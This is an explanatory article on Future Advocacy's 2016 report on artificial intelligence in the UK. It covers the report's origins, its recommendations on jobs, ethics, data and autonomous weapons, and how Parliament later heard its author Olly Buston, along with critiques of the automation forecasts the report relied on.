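# "An Intelligent Future?": Future Advocacy's 2016 report on artificial intelligence in the UK

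## Where the report came from, its launch and its press coverage

*An Intelligent Future? Maximising the opportunities and minimising the risks of artificial intelligence in the UK* is a policy report that Future Advocacy, a London think tank and consultancy, published in late 2016. It deals with what governments can do about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks people once thought needed a human mind, such as recognising speech or translating text. Olly Buston, Future Advocacy's founder and chief executive, wrote the report, according to *Olly Buston*, a short profile from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

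The campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists the report online in *An intelligent future?*. The listing's summary begins with the gains that Future Advocacy expected from AI in productivity, public services and science. It then describes the risks, which include upheaval in the job market, concerns about privacy and accountability as software gets better at analysing personal data, and machines replacing people in military decisions. The report also has a section on the military uses of AI and an opinion poll about fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

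AI in 2016 was much narrower than what came later. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go, but it could do nothing else. In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted that translation software still struggled with syntax, that nobody had yet built a "general" AI akin to human intelligence, and that experts disagreed about whether anyone could. Anyone forecasting AI's effect on British jobs that autumn was extrapolating from systems like these.

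### Olly Buston and Future Advocacy

Buston's earlier campaigns had little to do with computers. *Olly Buston*, his contributor profile on the website of Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, lists a post in Washington as senior advocacy officer for Oxfam International, the confederation of aid charities. ITU adds that he led Oxfam's global education campaign from there. Board Agenda also credits him as a key architect of Make Poverty History, the coalition of British charities that pressed rich countries in 2005 for debt relief, more aid and fairer trade. He spent seven years as Europe director of ONE, an anti-poverty campaign co-founded by the singer Bono, and was a director of Walk Free, a movement against modern slavery.

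According to ITU, he had also been "an Executive Director of the UK Labour Party", a job that Board Agenda does not mention. Future Advocacy's later entry on the jobs site PolitJobs omits the "an", which makes it sound as if the party had only one executive director. ITU's wording is probably safer, because Labour's chief official is its general secretary.

These jobs all involved persuading governments, as did Future Advocacy's work. Board Agenda and ITU both describe the Future Advocacy of the time as a think tank, which publishes research in the hope of changing policy, and a consultancy, which does paid work for clients. Later descriptions omit the think tank. In *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, the National Farmers' Union (NFU) calls the organisation an advocacy, campaigning and communications agency. The NFU also says Buston ran policy and government relations for the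 chef Jamie Oliver for seven years, on causes such as food standards in trade deals and junk-food advertising to children. Future Advocacy now calls itself a consultancy, and its clients include the Elton John AIDS Foundation and the men's health charity Movember.

Future Advocacy has continued to work on AI, and lists research on the subject for the NHS, the Wellcome Trust and the World Wide Web Foundation. Its best-known stunt came in 2019, when it made fake videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn to warn about misinformation. This later work is not evidence that people read the 2016 report.

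It is unknown who paid for the report. ITU, Board Agenda and Stop Killer Robots describe it without naming a funder or a client. The funding matters because Future Advocacy does research on commission, and a technology company and a trade union would probably want different reports on automation. Future Advocacy may have paid for the report itself, as consultancies sometimes do to show possible clients their work, but this is a guess.

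### The debate in Westminster

The report came out during a busy few weeks for AI in British politics. Much of the activity came from the Commons Science and Technology Committee, a select committee. Select committees are groups of MPs or peers that take evidence on a subject and publish recommendations, which the government is expected to answer but need not follow. Many of them monitor one department or office. This committee's formal task was to examine the Government Office for Science, the civil servants who support the government's chief scientific adviser.

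The committee asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI, and ministers could not produce one. So in March 2016 the MPs opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. They received 67 written submissions, visited DeepMind and heard 12 witnesses, including academics, people from the robotics and computing industries, public research funders and a group worried about lethal autonomous weapons. Their report came out on 12 October.

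The MPs found no consensus on jobs. Some of their sources expected unemployment to rise as machines replaced workers. Others thought that new jobs would make up for the lost ones, or that AI would help people do more in the jobs they had. There was more agreement that automation would raise productivity. The MPs cited a 2015 estimate by Barclays Bank that investing £1.24 billion in automation could add £60.5 billion to the value of British manufacturing over a decade, or almost £49 for each pound invested. This estimate, which rests on a survey of manufacturers and the bank's own modelling, deserves some suspicion.

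The committee's sources broadly agreed that education and training had to change, whatever happened to the number of jobs. The MPs bluntly criticised the government on this point. It still had not published its promised Digital Strategy. In 2013 it had named robotics and autonomous systems as one of "Eight Great Technologies" in which Britain could lead the world, but it had no strategy for the skills or investment this would take. In March 2015 it had promised a leadership council for the field, but the MPs saw no sign of one.

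The ethical half of the committee's report covered bias that designers accidentally build into systems, decisions nobody can explain, and how to check that a system behaves as intended. The MPs did not ask for a law, but they wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to work out principles, advise the government and encourage public debate. In the committee's press notice, published on WiredGov as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said it was too soon for sector-wide rules but that scrutiny had to begin at once. Google, Amazon and other companies had just formed a "Partnership on AI" to consider the risks and benefits. Mathias welcomed this but said it did not absolve the government of its responsibilities.

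The committee proposed housing the commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The Alan Turing Institute (2016) wrote to the committee about the idea on 21 October, nine days after the committee published it, and the committee released the letter on 3 November.

On 9 November the Government Office for Science published its own overview of what AI could mean for decision-making in government and elsewhere. The MPs' committee was responsible for scrutinising this office, but the overview would have taken months to prepare and is unlikely to have been a response to the committee. It was more hopeful in tone than the MPs had been. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the digital minister, Matt Hancock, had written the foreword and presented AI as a route to a more prosperous economy. The overview also covered ethics and the labour market. Flood (2016),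 in *Public sector use of AI will only succeed if public trust secured*, highlighted the chief scientific adviser's warning that ethics and governance had to be high on the agenda.

Backbench MPs were also organising, often under the label "the Fourth Industrial Revolution", a fashionable name for the combined effect of AI, robotics and related technologies on the economy. The Conservative MP Alan Mak led Parliament's first debate on the subject in September 2016, according to the biographical note in *Getting to the Future First* (Mak, 2017). A month later he founded an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on it.

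A notice in the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee's *Science in Parliament* (2015), the journal of one APPG, defines APPGs as informal groups of members of both Houses with a common interest, and cautions that neither House has approved the journal's contents. An APPG can hold meetings and publish reports, but unlike a select committee it has no official powers, and outside organisations often do its paperwork. A separate APPG on Artificial Intelligence was formed in January 2017, after *An Intelligent Future?* appeared, with the Big Innovation Centre (2017), a London organisation that promotes innovation, as its secretariat.

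### When the report came out

The best evidence for the publication date is the web address of Future Advocacy's PDF, which is linked in a briefing on AI by the House of Commons Library, the impartial research service for MPs. The address contains the number 1477414774159. Web software commonly records time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, and read that way the number gives 25 October 2016, just before six in the evening in London. The string of letters and digits before it starts with what looks like a second time stamp, in hexadecimal, for ten seconds earlier, and the two are very unlikely to be so close by coincidence.

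The time stamp shows when one file was uploaded, which may not be the day the report was published. The file's name ends in "-3", so there may have been earlier versions, and Future Advocacy may have uploaded the file some days before announcing the report. Board Agenda's profile called the report "recently published" and listed an article by Buston from 13 December, which is consistent with publication in the autumn but doesn't narrow the date much.

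Even so, the order of events is fairly clear. The Commons committee published its report on 12 October, but it had settled the text by 13 September, when it ordered the report to be printed. *An Intelligent Future?* could have influenced the MPs only if it was circulating about six weeks before the upload, and nothing suggests that it was. The two reports overlap considerably, especially on jobs and ethics. If either borrowed from the other, it would have to be Future Advocacy, which had little time to do so in the thirteen days between the committee's publication and the upload. More probably, both drew on an existing debate.

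As for a launch, ITU, Board Agenda and Stop Killer Robots mention no event, no speakers and no foreword.

### Press coverage

Only two pieces of press coverage from 2016 are known, both from December, and Buston wrote one of them himself. His article, titled "Artificial intelligence revolution", appeared in Board Agenda on 13 December, seven weeks after the upload. The magazine introduced it as an assessment of the benefits and risks of a technology that people were calling the next big disruptive force in business and public services. The article brought the subject to company directors, but it is little evidence of what independent journalists thought of the report, because it came from the report's own author.

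A week later Share Radio, a British station that specialised in money and personal finance, broadcast an interview with Buston by its reporter Tom Hill. The station's web page for the interview, *UK Think-tank Future Advocacy’s founder Olly Buston discusses the possibility of robots* (Frost, 2016), is entirely about work. It quotes an estimate, credited only to "one study", that about 35% of current British jobs were at high risk of automation over the next 20 years. In such forecasts, "high risk" means that machines could technically do the job within the period, not that the job is expected to disappear. The page does not mention *An Intelligent Future?*, and it is unclear whether the report, uploaded two months earlier, was the reason for the interview.

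The official documents got press coverage more easily. Flood (2016), in *MPs*, covered the Commons committee's findings for the trade site Think Digital Partners on the day they came out, and he covered the Government Office for Science overview within a week of its release. A consultancy has to work harder for coverage than a select committee, which has a press officer and a claim on the government's attention, and whose criticism of ministers makes an easy story to write. No independent news story or review of *An Intelligent Future?* from those months has come to light.

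## What the report recommended, and what has happened since

Buston's article for company directors is the best guide to what he wanted from the government. In it, he attributes one recommendation, about jobs, to *An Intelligent Future?* by name. He also discusses opaque software and personal data, but does not say whether the report made the same points. It probably made some of them, since Stop Killer Robots' summary also mentions privacy and accountability.

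### Jobs and automation

According to Board Agenda, the report called on the government to commission detailed research into which jobs are most at risk, by sector, geography, age group and gender. Future Advocacy wanted the government to follow this with a strategy for the expected job losses, combining retraining, job creation, and financial and psychological support.

Like the MPs, Buston found no agreement on whether AI would cause mass unemployment, and he did not take a side. He thought nearly everyone accepted that employment would change on an unprecedented scale and that some places and groups would suffer more than others. The recommendation depends on this last point, because a general training policy might be enough if the losses were spread evenly, but if they fall on particular towns, the government needs to know which ones. Buston gave the example of call centres, which he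 said employed about a million people in areas already hit by industrial decline. He expected most of these jobs to disappear once the software was good enough, though he gave no date.

"An Intelligent Future?" also recommended that schools teach the abilities it described as hardest to automate, such as creativity, lateral thinking and caring, alongside science and mathematics. Creativity now seems easier to automate than it did in 2016, since software can write and draw.

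The article gives no national estimate of jobs at risk, so it is unclear which forecast the report relied on. It was most likely the unnamed study that Frost cited on Share Radio's page. That study's figure of 35% over 20 years matches an estimate that the consulting firm Deloitte published in 2014 with the Oxford academics Carl Frey and Michael Osborne.

Frey and Osborne had devised their method for the United States a year earlier. They took descriptions of 702 occupations and, with a group of machine-learning researchers, judged for 70 of them whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the work. They then fitted a statistical model to those judgements, using nine features that make a job hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. They used the model to estimate a probability of automation for every occupation and called anything above 70% high risk.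 High-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, and the British equivalent was 35%. The 35% is therefore the share of people in occupations that resemble the ones a few researchers thought machines could do. It doesn't account for what the machines would cost, whether customers would accept them or what new jobs might appear.

Lawson, in *These are the droids you're looking for*, a paper for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, accepts that 30 to 40% of British work is at high risk of automation and finds such studies useful as a rough guide. But he also calls them subjective and unclear about timing, and says the risk they estimate may not translate into actual job losses. Other methods give much lower numbers. In *AI and jobs*, a 2018 article from AI for Good, Future Advocacy itself reported an estimate by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that 14% of jobs in 32 countries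 had a high probability of automation and another 32% would change significantly.

If economists disagree this much about national totals, their estimates for one age group in one region will be even less reliable, which is a problem for Future Advocacy's recommendation. Buston could fairly reply that the ranking of jobs by risk matters more than the totals. A call-centre worker is probably at more risk than a nurse whichever forecast is right, and a government mostly needs to know such differences to decide where to spend its retraining money.

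Other think tanks thought Britain's problem was too little automation. In *Managing automation*, IPPR expected the economy to reallocate jobs rather than eliminate them, and argued that the government should speed this up. The RSA's *8 key takeaways from our new report on AI, robotics and automation* (2017) reported a poll in which just 14% of British business leaders were investing in AI and robotics or planned to soon. None of this contradicts Future Advocacy, since a government can encourage automation and also retrain the people it displaces, but it does make a plan for mass displacement look less urgent than it did in Buston's article.

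Buston had written that AI might have a more profound impact than the industrial revolution, and over a shorter time. The historian David Edgerton objected to this kind of language in evidence to a House of Lords committee in December 2017, published by UK Parliament. He pointed out that an American sociologist had announced a "fourth industrial revolution" in 1948, based on atomic energy and supersonic transport. He then read out a 1963 speech in which Harold Wilson, soon to be prime minister, warned that computers were transforming white-collar work. Edgerton called most such rhetoric "reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago". These precedents are a good reason to distrust sweeping language, but they are little help in judging how AI will affect call centres.

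By 2018 Future Advocacy was making much the same requests of governments in general. It now wanted the research to cover educational attainment and social class too. It also wanted research into taxation and incomes, including trials of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. The 2016 report may also have discussed tax. *Artificial intelligence and automation in the UK* (Points and Potton, 2017), the Commons Library briefing, cites it immediately before some articles on Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show what Future Advocacy thought of the proposal.

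In July 2025 the government still had no public estimate of job losses. Asked for one, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was planning for "a range of plausible outcomes" and monitoring the data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, three ministers gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). CPA UK's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) put 70% of British workers in roles "exposed" to AI. This is a broader category than high risk, because AI may either help or replace people in exposed jobs.

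### Ethics and accountability

In the article, Buston complains that people often do not know that an AI system has played a part in a decision about them, and that even the scientists who write the code may struggle to explain the result. Buston adds that outsiders cannot easily check the result because so much of the data is private.

His example was software that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. He wrote that it was twice as likely to flag black people wrongly, and that intellectual property law shielded it from scrutiny. He did not name the product, but the description fits COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica had investigated in May 2016. Its reporters compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in one Florida county with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not, the software had rated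 black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

The case supports Buston a little less than it seems to. ProPublica found the disparity by checking the results, without seeing the formula. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and this was also broadly true. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can both avoid the disparity ProPublica found and mean the same chance of reoffending for each group. A court could have a full explanation of every score and still have to choose between these two standards of fairness.

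Buston thought businesses would probably have to give explanations that ordinary people could understand. This was more a prediction than a demand, and he based it partly on the European Union's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. He said the regulation included a "right to explanation" for decisions that significantly affect people's lives, but he may have read too much into it. The explicit reference to an explanation is in the preamble, which is not binding, and lawyers were soon arguing about whether the right existed.

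The strongest objection is that nobody could supply the explanations. In late 2017 the Lords committee asked two companies that used or sold AI about this. Joseph Reger of the technology firm Fujitsu said that anyone who opened up a trained machine-learning system would find a couple of million numbers that did not explain its decisions. He thought the training data mattered far more, since a credit-rating system picks up racial bias from the records it learns from. Paul Clarke of the online grocer Ocado wanted more transparency but said that current technology could not provide it for many systems. He proposed judging AI by the quality of its decisions and comparing it with people, who are biased and opaque too. Osborne, the co-author of the jobs forecast, similarly wrote in a blog post for the think tank Policy Exchange that algorithms can often avoid the biases of human judgement.

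Clarke added, though, that people would have to choose where to use AI "and maybe where not to use it". Clarke thereby conceded very little about a grocer's recommendations but most of what Buston wanted for prison sentences, because a court that must give the defendant reasons could not use software that cannot explain its output.

The witnesses were less sure who should answer for mistakes. Clarke listed the people who supply the data, build the system, check it and operate it, and expected the courts to decide case by case. Reger thought the company that sells the final product should be responsible, since no customer could work out who had done what earlier in the supply chain. He wanted a national AI council that included sceptics, but no watchdog. Clarke confirmed the chairman's suggestion that none of the companies present had published ethical guidelines on AI.

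Britain still had no general AI law in June 2026, when Lord Holmes told the Lords that the country needed a cross-sector bill "now" (Hansard, 2026). Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has rewritten the rules on automated decisions in the British version of the GDPR. The Act gives organisations more freedom to let software decide alone, but people can still contest a significant decision and ask for a human to review it.

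### Personal data

Buston thought that consent to data collection had become a farce, because customers tick a box without reading the terms and the company knows it. He wanted people to have a clearer idea of who collects what data and why, and he called for a "New Deal on Data" between citizens, businesses and governments. Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already been using the phrase for several years to mean that people should own their data, control its use and be able to destroy it. Buston's article does not say what the deal would contain, so it is hard to tell whether he wanted anything as strong.

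He told businesses that they would gain from the deal too, because a public that distrusts companies with its data may come to oppose AI altogether. Clarke made a similar point to the Lords committee, but also described how hard that trust is to earn. Ocado's customers expect the website to remember that they dislike fish, but some would be offended if it correctly assumed they were vegan.

Giving individuals more control over their data could make that data less useful. Reger warned that most uses of consumer data work only when nearly everyone contributes, so results get worse if whole groups opt out, particularly in public administration. Clarke wanted commercial data, explicitly excluding private personal data, to move more freely between companies, with labels setting out the permitted uses. A review of the AI industry that Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti carried out for the government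 tried to address the problem with "data trusts", agreed frameworks for sharing data securely and to mutual benefit. *Recommendations of the review* (2017) recommended that the government and industry develop them together. Such trusts might have formed part of a New Deal on Data, although the review's main aim was to get more data to developers.

The government did create a new institution, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Royal Society's *Data management* reports that the government announced it in the budget of 22 November 2017, after the national academies held a seminar on what a body for the stewardship of data should do. Several organisations could claim some credit. The Commons committee had asked for its standing commission in October 2016. Nesta, a foundation that promotes innovation, had proposed a new oversight body for AI earlier that year, and traces the Centre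 to that proposal. Buston's article does not ask for a new body, so there is no good reason to trace the Centre to Future Advocacy.

In 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. By 2026 much of the argument about data had shifted to copyright and whether AI companies may train their models on other people's books, music and pictures. Buston's article does not discuss that question.

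### Research funding and long-term safety

The only research that Buston's article asks the government to fund is on jobs. The report may also have called for more money for AI research, which would have been in line with other advice to the government at the time. Four days before the upload, the Council for Science and Technology's *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence* (2016), a letter to the prime minister from her scientific advisers, argued that these technologies should be an important part of industrial strategy and that Britain could build on its existing strengths.

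The state can attach conditions to its money, which is one argument for public funding even though companies were already spending heavily, as Buston himself pointed out. The Hall and Pesenti review, for example, recommended that publicly funded projects publish their data in machine-readable form. The larger need now is computing power, and in January 2025 the government accepted a plan to expand the public supply available to researchers at least twentyfold by 2030.

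Long-term safety is the problem of keeping AI systems safe and under human control as they become much more capable. Neither Buston's article nor the summary from Stop Killer Robots mentions it. The closest Buston came was in advice to directors about business planning. He told them that people underestimate the long-term effects of technology because they expect linear progress, when exponential progress is more likely.

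Parliament was also considering the subject in 2016. By May, four organisations that worked on catastrophic risks, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had submitted joint written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The committee's report that October had a section on safety and control.

Sceptics had a reasonable case at the time. The 1963 Wilson speech that Edgerton read out ended by warning that machines would assert their control over man unless man asserted his over them, and more than fifty years later they had not. At the same hearing, the statistician David Spiegelhalter recalled the "utter puff" about AI of thirty years before, and the roboticist Peter McOwan said that current AI only found patterns in data. But one false alarm in 1963 is weak evidence about later machines, and the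 systems of 2026 are far more general than anything those witnesses had seen.

Since 2023 Britain has had a state body, now called the AI Security Institute, that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. The law firm Stephenson Harwood thought a limited law on such models might follow in late 2026.

### Autonomous weapons

According to Stop Killer Robots, a Future Advocacy survey found that 50% of the British people polled supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots does not name the pollster or give the sample size, date or wording of the question. Two years later, Future Advocacy referred to its "annual survey" of British attitudes to AI, and the weapons question may have been part of the first one.

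The 50% is hard to interpret without the question's wording, because the other half may have opposed a ban or had no opinion. Jordan (2013), in *'Killer robots' expected by 2033*, reported a YouGov poll in which 44% supported Britain signing an international agreement to ban such weapons, 27% opposed it and 30% did not know. Among people with a view, about 62% were in favour. Liberal Democrat voters supported it by 61% to 21%, while supporters of the UK Independence Party were almost evenly split. YouGov also found that 54% of British adults expected robots to fight in many battles within 20 years, so some of those who wanted a ban presumably doubted that it would work.

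The change from 44% to 50% between the two polls may not show a rise in support. YouGov asked about signing an international agreement, while Future Advocacy may have asked about a ban in general, which is easier to support. The six-point gap is small enough that a change of wording could explain all of it.

Later polls used different questions again. In December 2018, Ipsos surveyed people in several countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% of respondents opposed the use of these weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Amnesty International put opposition in Britain at 54%. Both organisations belonged to the campaign, which had paid for the poll. A person can oppose the use of a weapon and still doubt that Britain should give it up by treaty, so the 54% cannot be compared directly with the earlier figures either.

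It was also unclear what a ban would cover. The Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no existing weapon came close to doing. In its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, the House of Lords committee on AI complained that this definition differed from those of other governments and asked for it to be changed. The government refused. Under the ministry's definition, Britain could have supported a ban without giving up any weapons, which is probably not what Future Advocacy's respondents had in mind.

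## How Parliament used the report and heard its author

The Commons Library briefing of 21 December 2017 cites *An Intelligent Future?* several times and is the clearest case of anyone in Parliament using the report. Buston spoke at two meetings in Parliament that autumn, but he relied mainly on newer research, and nobody at the Lords hearing mentioned the 2016 report.

### The Commons Library briefing

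Points and Potton wrote the briefing for the impartial Library and had no reason to promote Future Advocacy. Their PDF contains 13 links to the report, but a web address that runs over two lines can produce two links, so the briefing probably cites the report six or seven times.

Points and Potton first cite the report among general sources on AI, next to the Commons committee's report, the Government Office for Science overview and a Royal Society report on machine learning, so they probably used it there for background. They cite it again after the forecasts of job losses, beside a paper on economic growth by the consulting firm Accenture and a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The second citation may have been for a point about how much AI could add to the economy, or how soon.

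The last group of citations is in a passage that also covers killer robots, robot taxes and basic income. Two of them appear next to a Royal Society survey of public attitudes, so the House of Commons Library was probably using Future Advocacy's opinion polling, the one part of a think tank's report that a researcher can't easily get elsewhere. For the job forecasts, Points and Potton went to the original studies by Frey and Osborne, Deloitte, the accounting firm PwC and the OECD.

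They did not link to the constituency study, although Future Advocacy had published it two months earlier and it was much more obviously useful to MPs. The omission is odder because the Library had some contact with Future Advocacy while the study was being prepared. In a later edition, Future Advocacy cites a personal communication from the Library, dated 13 September 2017, about the poor quality of local farming data.

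### The constituency study

Buston announced the study on 16 October 2017, the evening before it came out, at a meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence in the House of Lords. He was one of eight witnesses, and 131 people took part, according to the group's summary of the evidence, *Inequality, Education, Skills, and Jobs* (2017).

Some of the other witnesses were more alarmed than Buston. Calum Chace, who writes about AI and the economy, thought it highly likely that more than half the population would be unemployable within 30 years. John Hawksworth, PwC's chief UK economist, expected AI to make the economy 10% bigger by 2030, but he estimated that 30% of British jobs were at risk and wanted a stronger safety net. Buston had built his study on Hawksworth's figures, so their evidence that evening was not really independent.

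Buston hoped that local figures would make technological unemployment easier for people to relate to. In its overview of the meeting, the APPG wrote that some constituencies are at much higher risk than others, a point it very likely took from him. If so, the group was using the new study, and there is no sign that it used the 2016 report.

PwC had estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation in each sector, and the Office for National Statistics had counted the jobs in each sector in each constituency. Future Advocacy multiplied the two figures for each sector, added up the results and divided by the total number of jobs in the constituency. PwC's rate was about 56% for transport and storage, 46% for manufacturing, 44% for retail and wholesale, and less than 9% for education. A constituency with 10,000 transport jobs, 10,000 education jobs and no others would therefore have about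 32% of its jobs at high risk.

McCall (2017), in *These Are The Areas That Are Most At Risk From Job Automation*, an article for the website IFLScience, listed the constituencies at either end of the range:

| Highest share at high risk | % | Lowest share at high risk | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Harlington | 39.3 | Edinburgh South | 21.8 |
| Crawley | 37.8 | Glasgow North | 22.2 |
| North Warwickshire | 37.1 | Liverpool, West Derby | 22.3 |
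| Alyn and Deeside | 36.8 | Oxford East | 22.8 |
| Brentford and Isleworth | 36.8 | Wirral West | 22.9 |

Future Advocacy's main conclusion was that automation would hit hardest in the former industrial areas of the Midlands, the north of England and Scotland, many of which already had high unemployment. The constituencies at either end of the risk ranking fit this rather badly. The high-risk end includes Hayes and Harlington, which contains Heathrow airport, nearby Brentford and Isleworth, and Crawley, which has Gatwick. None is an old mining or steel town. Glasgow and Liverpool, which lost a great deal of industry, each have a constituency among the five safest. The broad regional pattern may still hold across the other 622 constituencies in the study, but the risk in any one place seems to depend most on whether the big local employer is a warehouse or a hospital.

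The numbers also depend heavily on PwC's estimates. Its national estimate of 30% was near the top of the range at the time. PwC's *UK Economic Outlook* (2017) compares Frey and Osborne's 35% with another estimate of about 10%. If PwC had agreed with the lower estimate and cut every sector's rate by two thirds, Hayes and Harlington would have had a rate of 13% and Edinburgh South 7%. The constituencies would have ranked in the same order, but far fewer newspapers would have been interested.

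When Future Advocacy updated the study, it described the method's weaknesses. *Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape* (Pick, Chowdhury and Buston, 2020) warns that the mix of sectors is only one influence on how many jobs are at risk, and sometimes not the most important. It gives the example of Japan, which has roughly the same mix as Britain with somewhat more manufacturing. PwC put only 21% of Japanese jobs at high risk, against 30% in Britain, partly because Japanese shop workers spend more of their time on management.

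The same thing could happen between two British towns, but Future Advocacy's method can't detect it because it applies one national rate to each sector. At Heathrow, for example, it treats cabin crew as no harder to replace than the average worker in transport and storage, which includes many drivers and warehouse staff.

The employment figures also leave out farming, the armed forces, many self-employed people and all of Northern Ireland. They count people where they work, which may not be where they live and vote, so an MP who wanted to know how many constituents were at risk would need different data. McCall wrote that people living in Hayes and Harlington would be the most affected, but many of Heathrow's workers commute from elsewhere.

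A ranking of places also looks less reliable than a ranking of jobs. By 2020 the top constituency was Heywood and Middleton, near Manchester, with 39%. It had not been in the top five in 2017, so its figure must have risen by at least about two percentage points. PwC's rates for each sector were the same in both editions, so the rise presumably came from the local job counts. New warehouses may have opened, or the counts for such small areas may be noisy.

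Pick and colleagues also made at least one arithmetical error. They wrote that 66,000 of Britain's 3.9 million health jobs were at risk, "or 17%", but 17% would be about 660,000.

The study got more press attention than *An Intelligent Future?* had, though some of the coverage was careless. The Week's *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030* predicted that robots would replace workers, whereas the study estimated the share of jobs that machines might be able to do. One in five was also roughly the figure for the constituency least at risk from automation. The article also referred to all 650 constituencies, but the study covered 632.

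### Buston before the House of Lords

Four weeks after the APPG meeting, on 14 November, Buston gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI. Its chair, Lord Clement-Jones, had co-chaired the APPG session, and two of the other peers present, Lord Holmes and the Bishop of Oxford, were also officers of the APPG. Some of the peers may therefore have already known Buston's work.

The other witnesses were Richard Susskind, a writer on technology and the professions who advised the Lord Chief Justice, and Henrietta Moore, director of the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London. Buston relied on the constituency study and gave its range as 20% to 40%, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He praised the government's recent review of the AI industry but thought no political party had done enough about the people and regions likely to lose out.

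Viscount Ridley said that people had been giving bloodcurdling warnings about automation since the threshing machine, and employment had gone up. Buston replied that earlier waves of automation had done great harm even if they created jobs in the end, and that fascism, communism and the Second World War arguably resulted in part from the inequalities of the Industrial Revolution. Ridley asked what had been fair about the 18th century. Buston said he was no historian of the period, suggested that there had at least been an equilibrium, and conceded that this might be "quite a weak answer".

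The report's author argued that a country can gain jobs overall while particular towns lose them, and that this had happened in the north and the Midlands within living memory. The Bishop of Oxford found the prospect of unequal disruption the most chilling thing he had heard in the inquiry. He had spent most of his life in Yorkshire, among communities recovering from the loss of mines and steelworks.

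Buston also suggested that Brexit and the election of Donald Trump were partly reactions against automation, but he offered no evidence for this. Future Advocacy was more cautious in 2020, when it compared voting in British cities and towns and said it was too early to suggest that digital technology had caused the difference between them.

Buston largely repeated the 2016 report's recommendation on jobs when he discussed regional inequality, though he now spoke of regional strategies that would include investment. He again used call centres as an example and again called for a new deal on data. He brought some of the thinking behind the report to the Lords in person, but he did not cite the report.

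Buston argued that the old division between capital and labour was breaking down. Capital used to provide the buildings and equipment while people did the work, but in future machines belonging to the owners of capital would do the work too. A state that depends on taxing wages would then have a problem. He called income tax the second-biggest source of revenue and said it discouraged hiring. Income tax was actually the biggest, which strengthens his point about revenue. But the tax that falls most directly on hiring is employers' National Insurance, which he did not mention.

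Tech Monitor had reported that the constituency study supported a robot tax, but Buston was less keen when he spoke to the Lords. He thought Bill Gates had proposed the tax slightly flippantly, to start a conversation, and that counting robots would be a bit silly when most automation is software. He welcomed trials of a universal basic income, including one planned in Fife, but worried that money would not replace the sense of purpose people get from work.

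Susskind thought remedies such as a basic income and "a little bit of tax on a robot" were much too small for a world in which a few people and companies owned the machines, the software and the data. Moore asked who would own the robots and suggested a sovereign wealth fund that would pay everyone a dividend. Buston had no detailed scheme of his own and wanted the government to pilot and study the options. This was a reasonable position for a small think tank, but it gave the committee little to recommend.

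### The dispute over job forecasts

Lord Levene asked how robust the predictions of job losses were. Susskind found many of them "entirely unreliable". He objected that the usual method, dividing a job into tasks and asking which ones a machine could do, assumes that machines will work the way people do now. He had told the committee earlier that patients want health rather than surgeons, and that the technology that replaces surgery may look nothing like a surgeon.

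This was a serious criticism of the constituency study, because PwC's rates came from an analysis of tasks. Susskind expected workers to be redeployed in the 2020s, but thought there would be far less work for people by the 2030s and 2040s, because machines would take the new jobs as well as the old ones. If he was right, forecasts like PwC's could easily be too low in the long run.

Moore called the predictions "evidence light", but thought people should keep making and working with them because there was nothing better. She singled out Buston's work as important for its attention to specific places.

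Buston agreed that everyone was still working out the answers, but he thought it mattered what would happen to existing society. He gave the example of a 55-year-old long-distance driver in Texas, who might not find an exciting conversation about a new society very relevant. He said local figures were less accurate than national ones but raised important questions.

Buston gave the peers the example of Hayes and Harlington, the constituency of the shadow chancellor, John McDonnell. It had the highest figure in the country, but Buston said it was "meaningless to stop there". The next step was to ask why, and the answer was Heathrow, because there is a lot of warehousing and driving work around an airport. He then wanted companies, politicians and others to meet locally and talk to the people who decide whom to hire and whether to use AI.

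This is a good defence of the study as a way to start a conversation. Heathrow's managers know far better than PwC which jobs they plan to automate, and a meeting with them would correct the crudest assumptions in the figures. But the defence does little to justify the study as a forecast, which is how most readers saw it presented, in a coloured map and a league table.

Peter McOwan, who had been on the APPG panel with Buston, told the Lords committee in December that constituency figures had caught people's interest, though he expected smaller losses.

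### What the Lords and the government took up

The Lords committee published its report in April 2018. Its pages on the labour market and retraining mention Future Advocacy repeatedly but do not cite *An Intelligent Future?* as a source. The peers used the constituency study to argue that automation might have little net effect on jobs nationally but still affect regions very differently.

The peers also drew on Future Advocacy's written evidence for the familiar warning that machines will not necessarily take over every job they could technically do. *AI in the UK* credits both Moore and Buston with the view that many predictions were "evidence light". In the transcript only Moore uses the phrase, though Buston broadly accepted the criticism.

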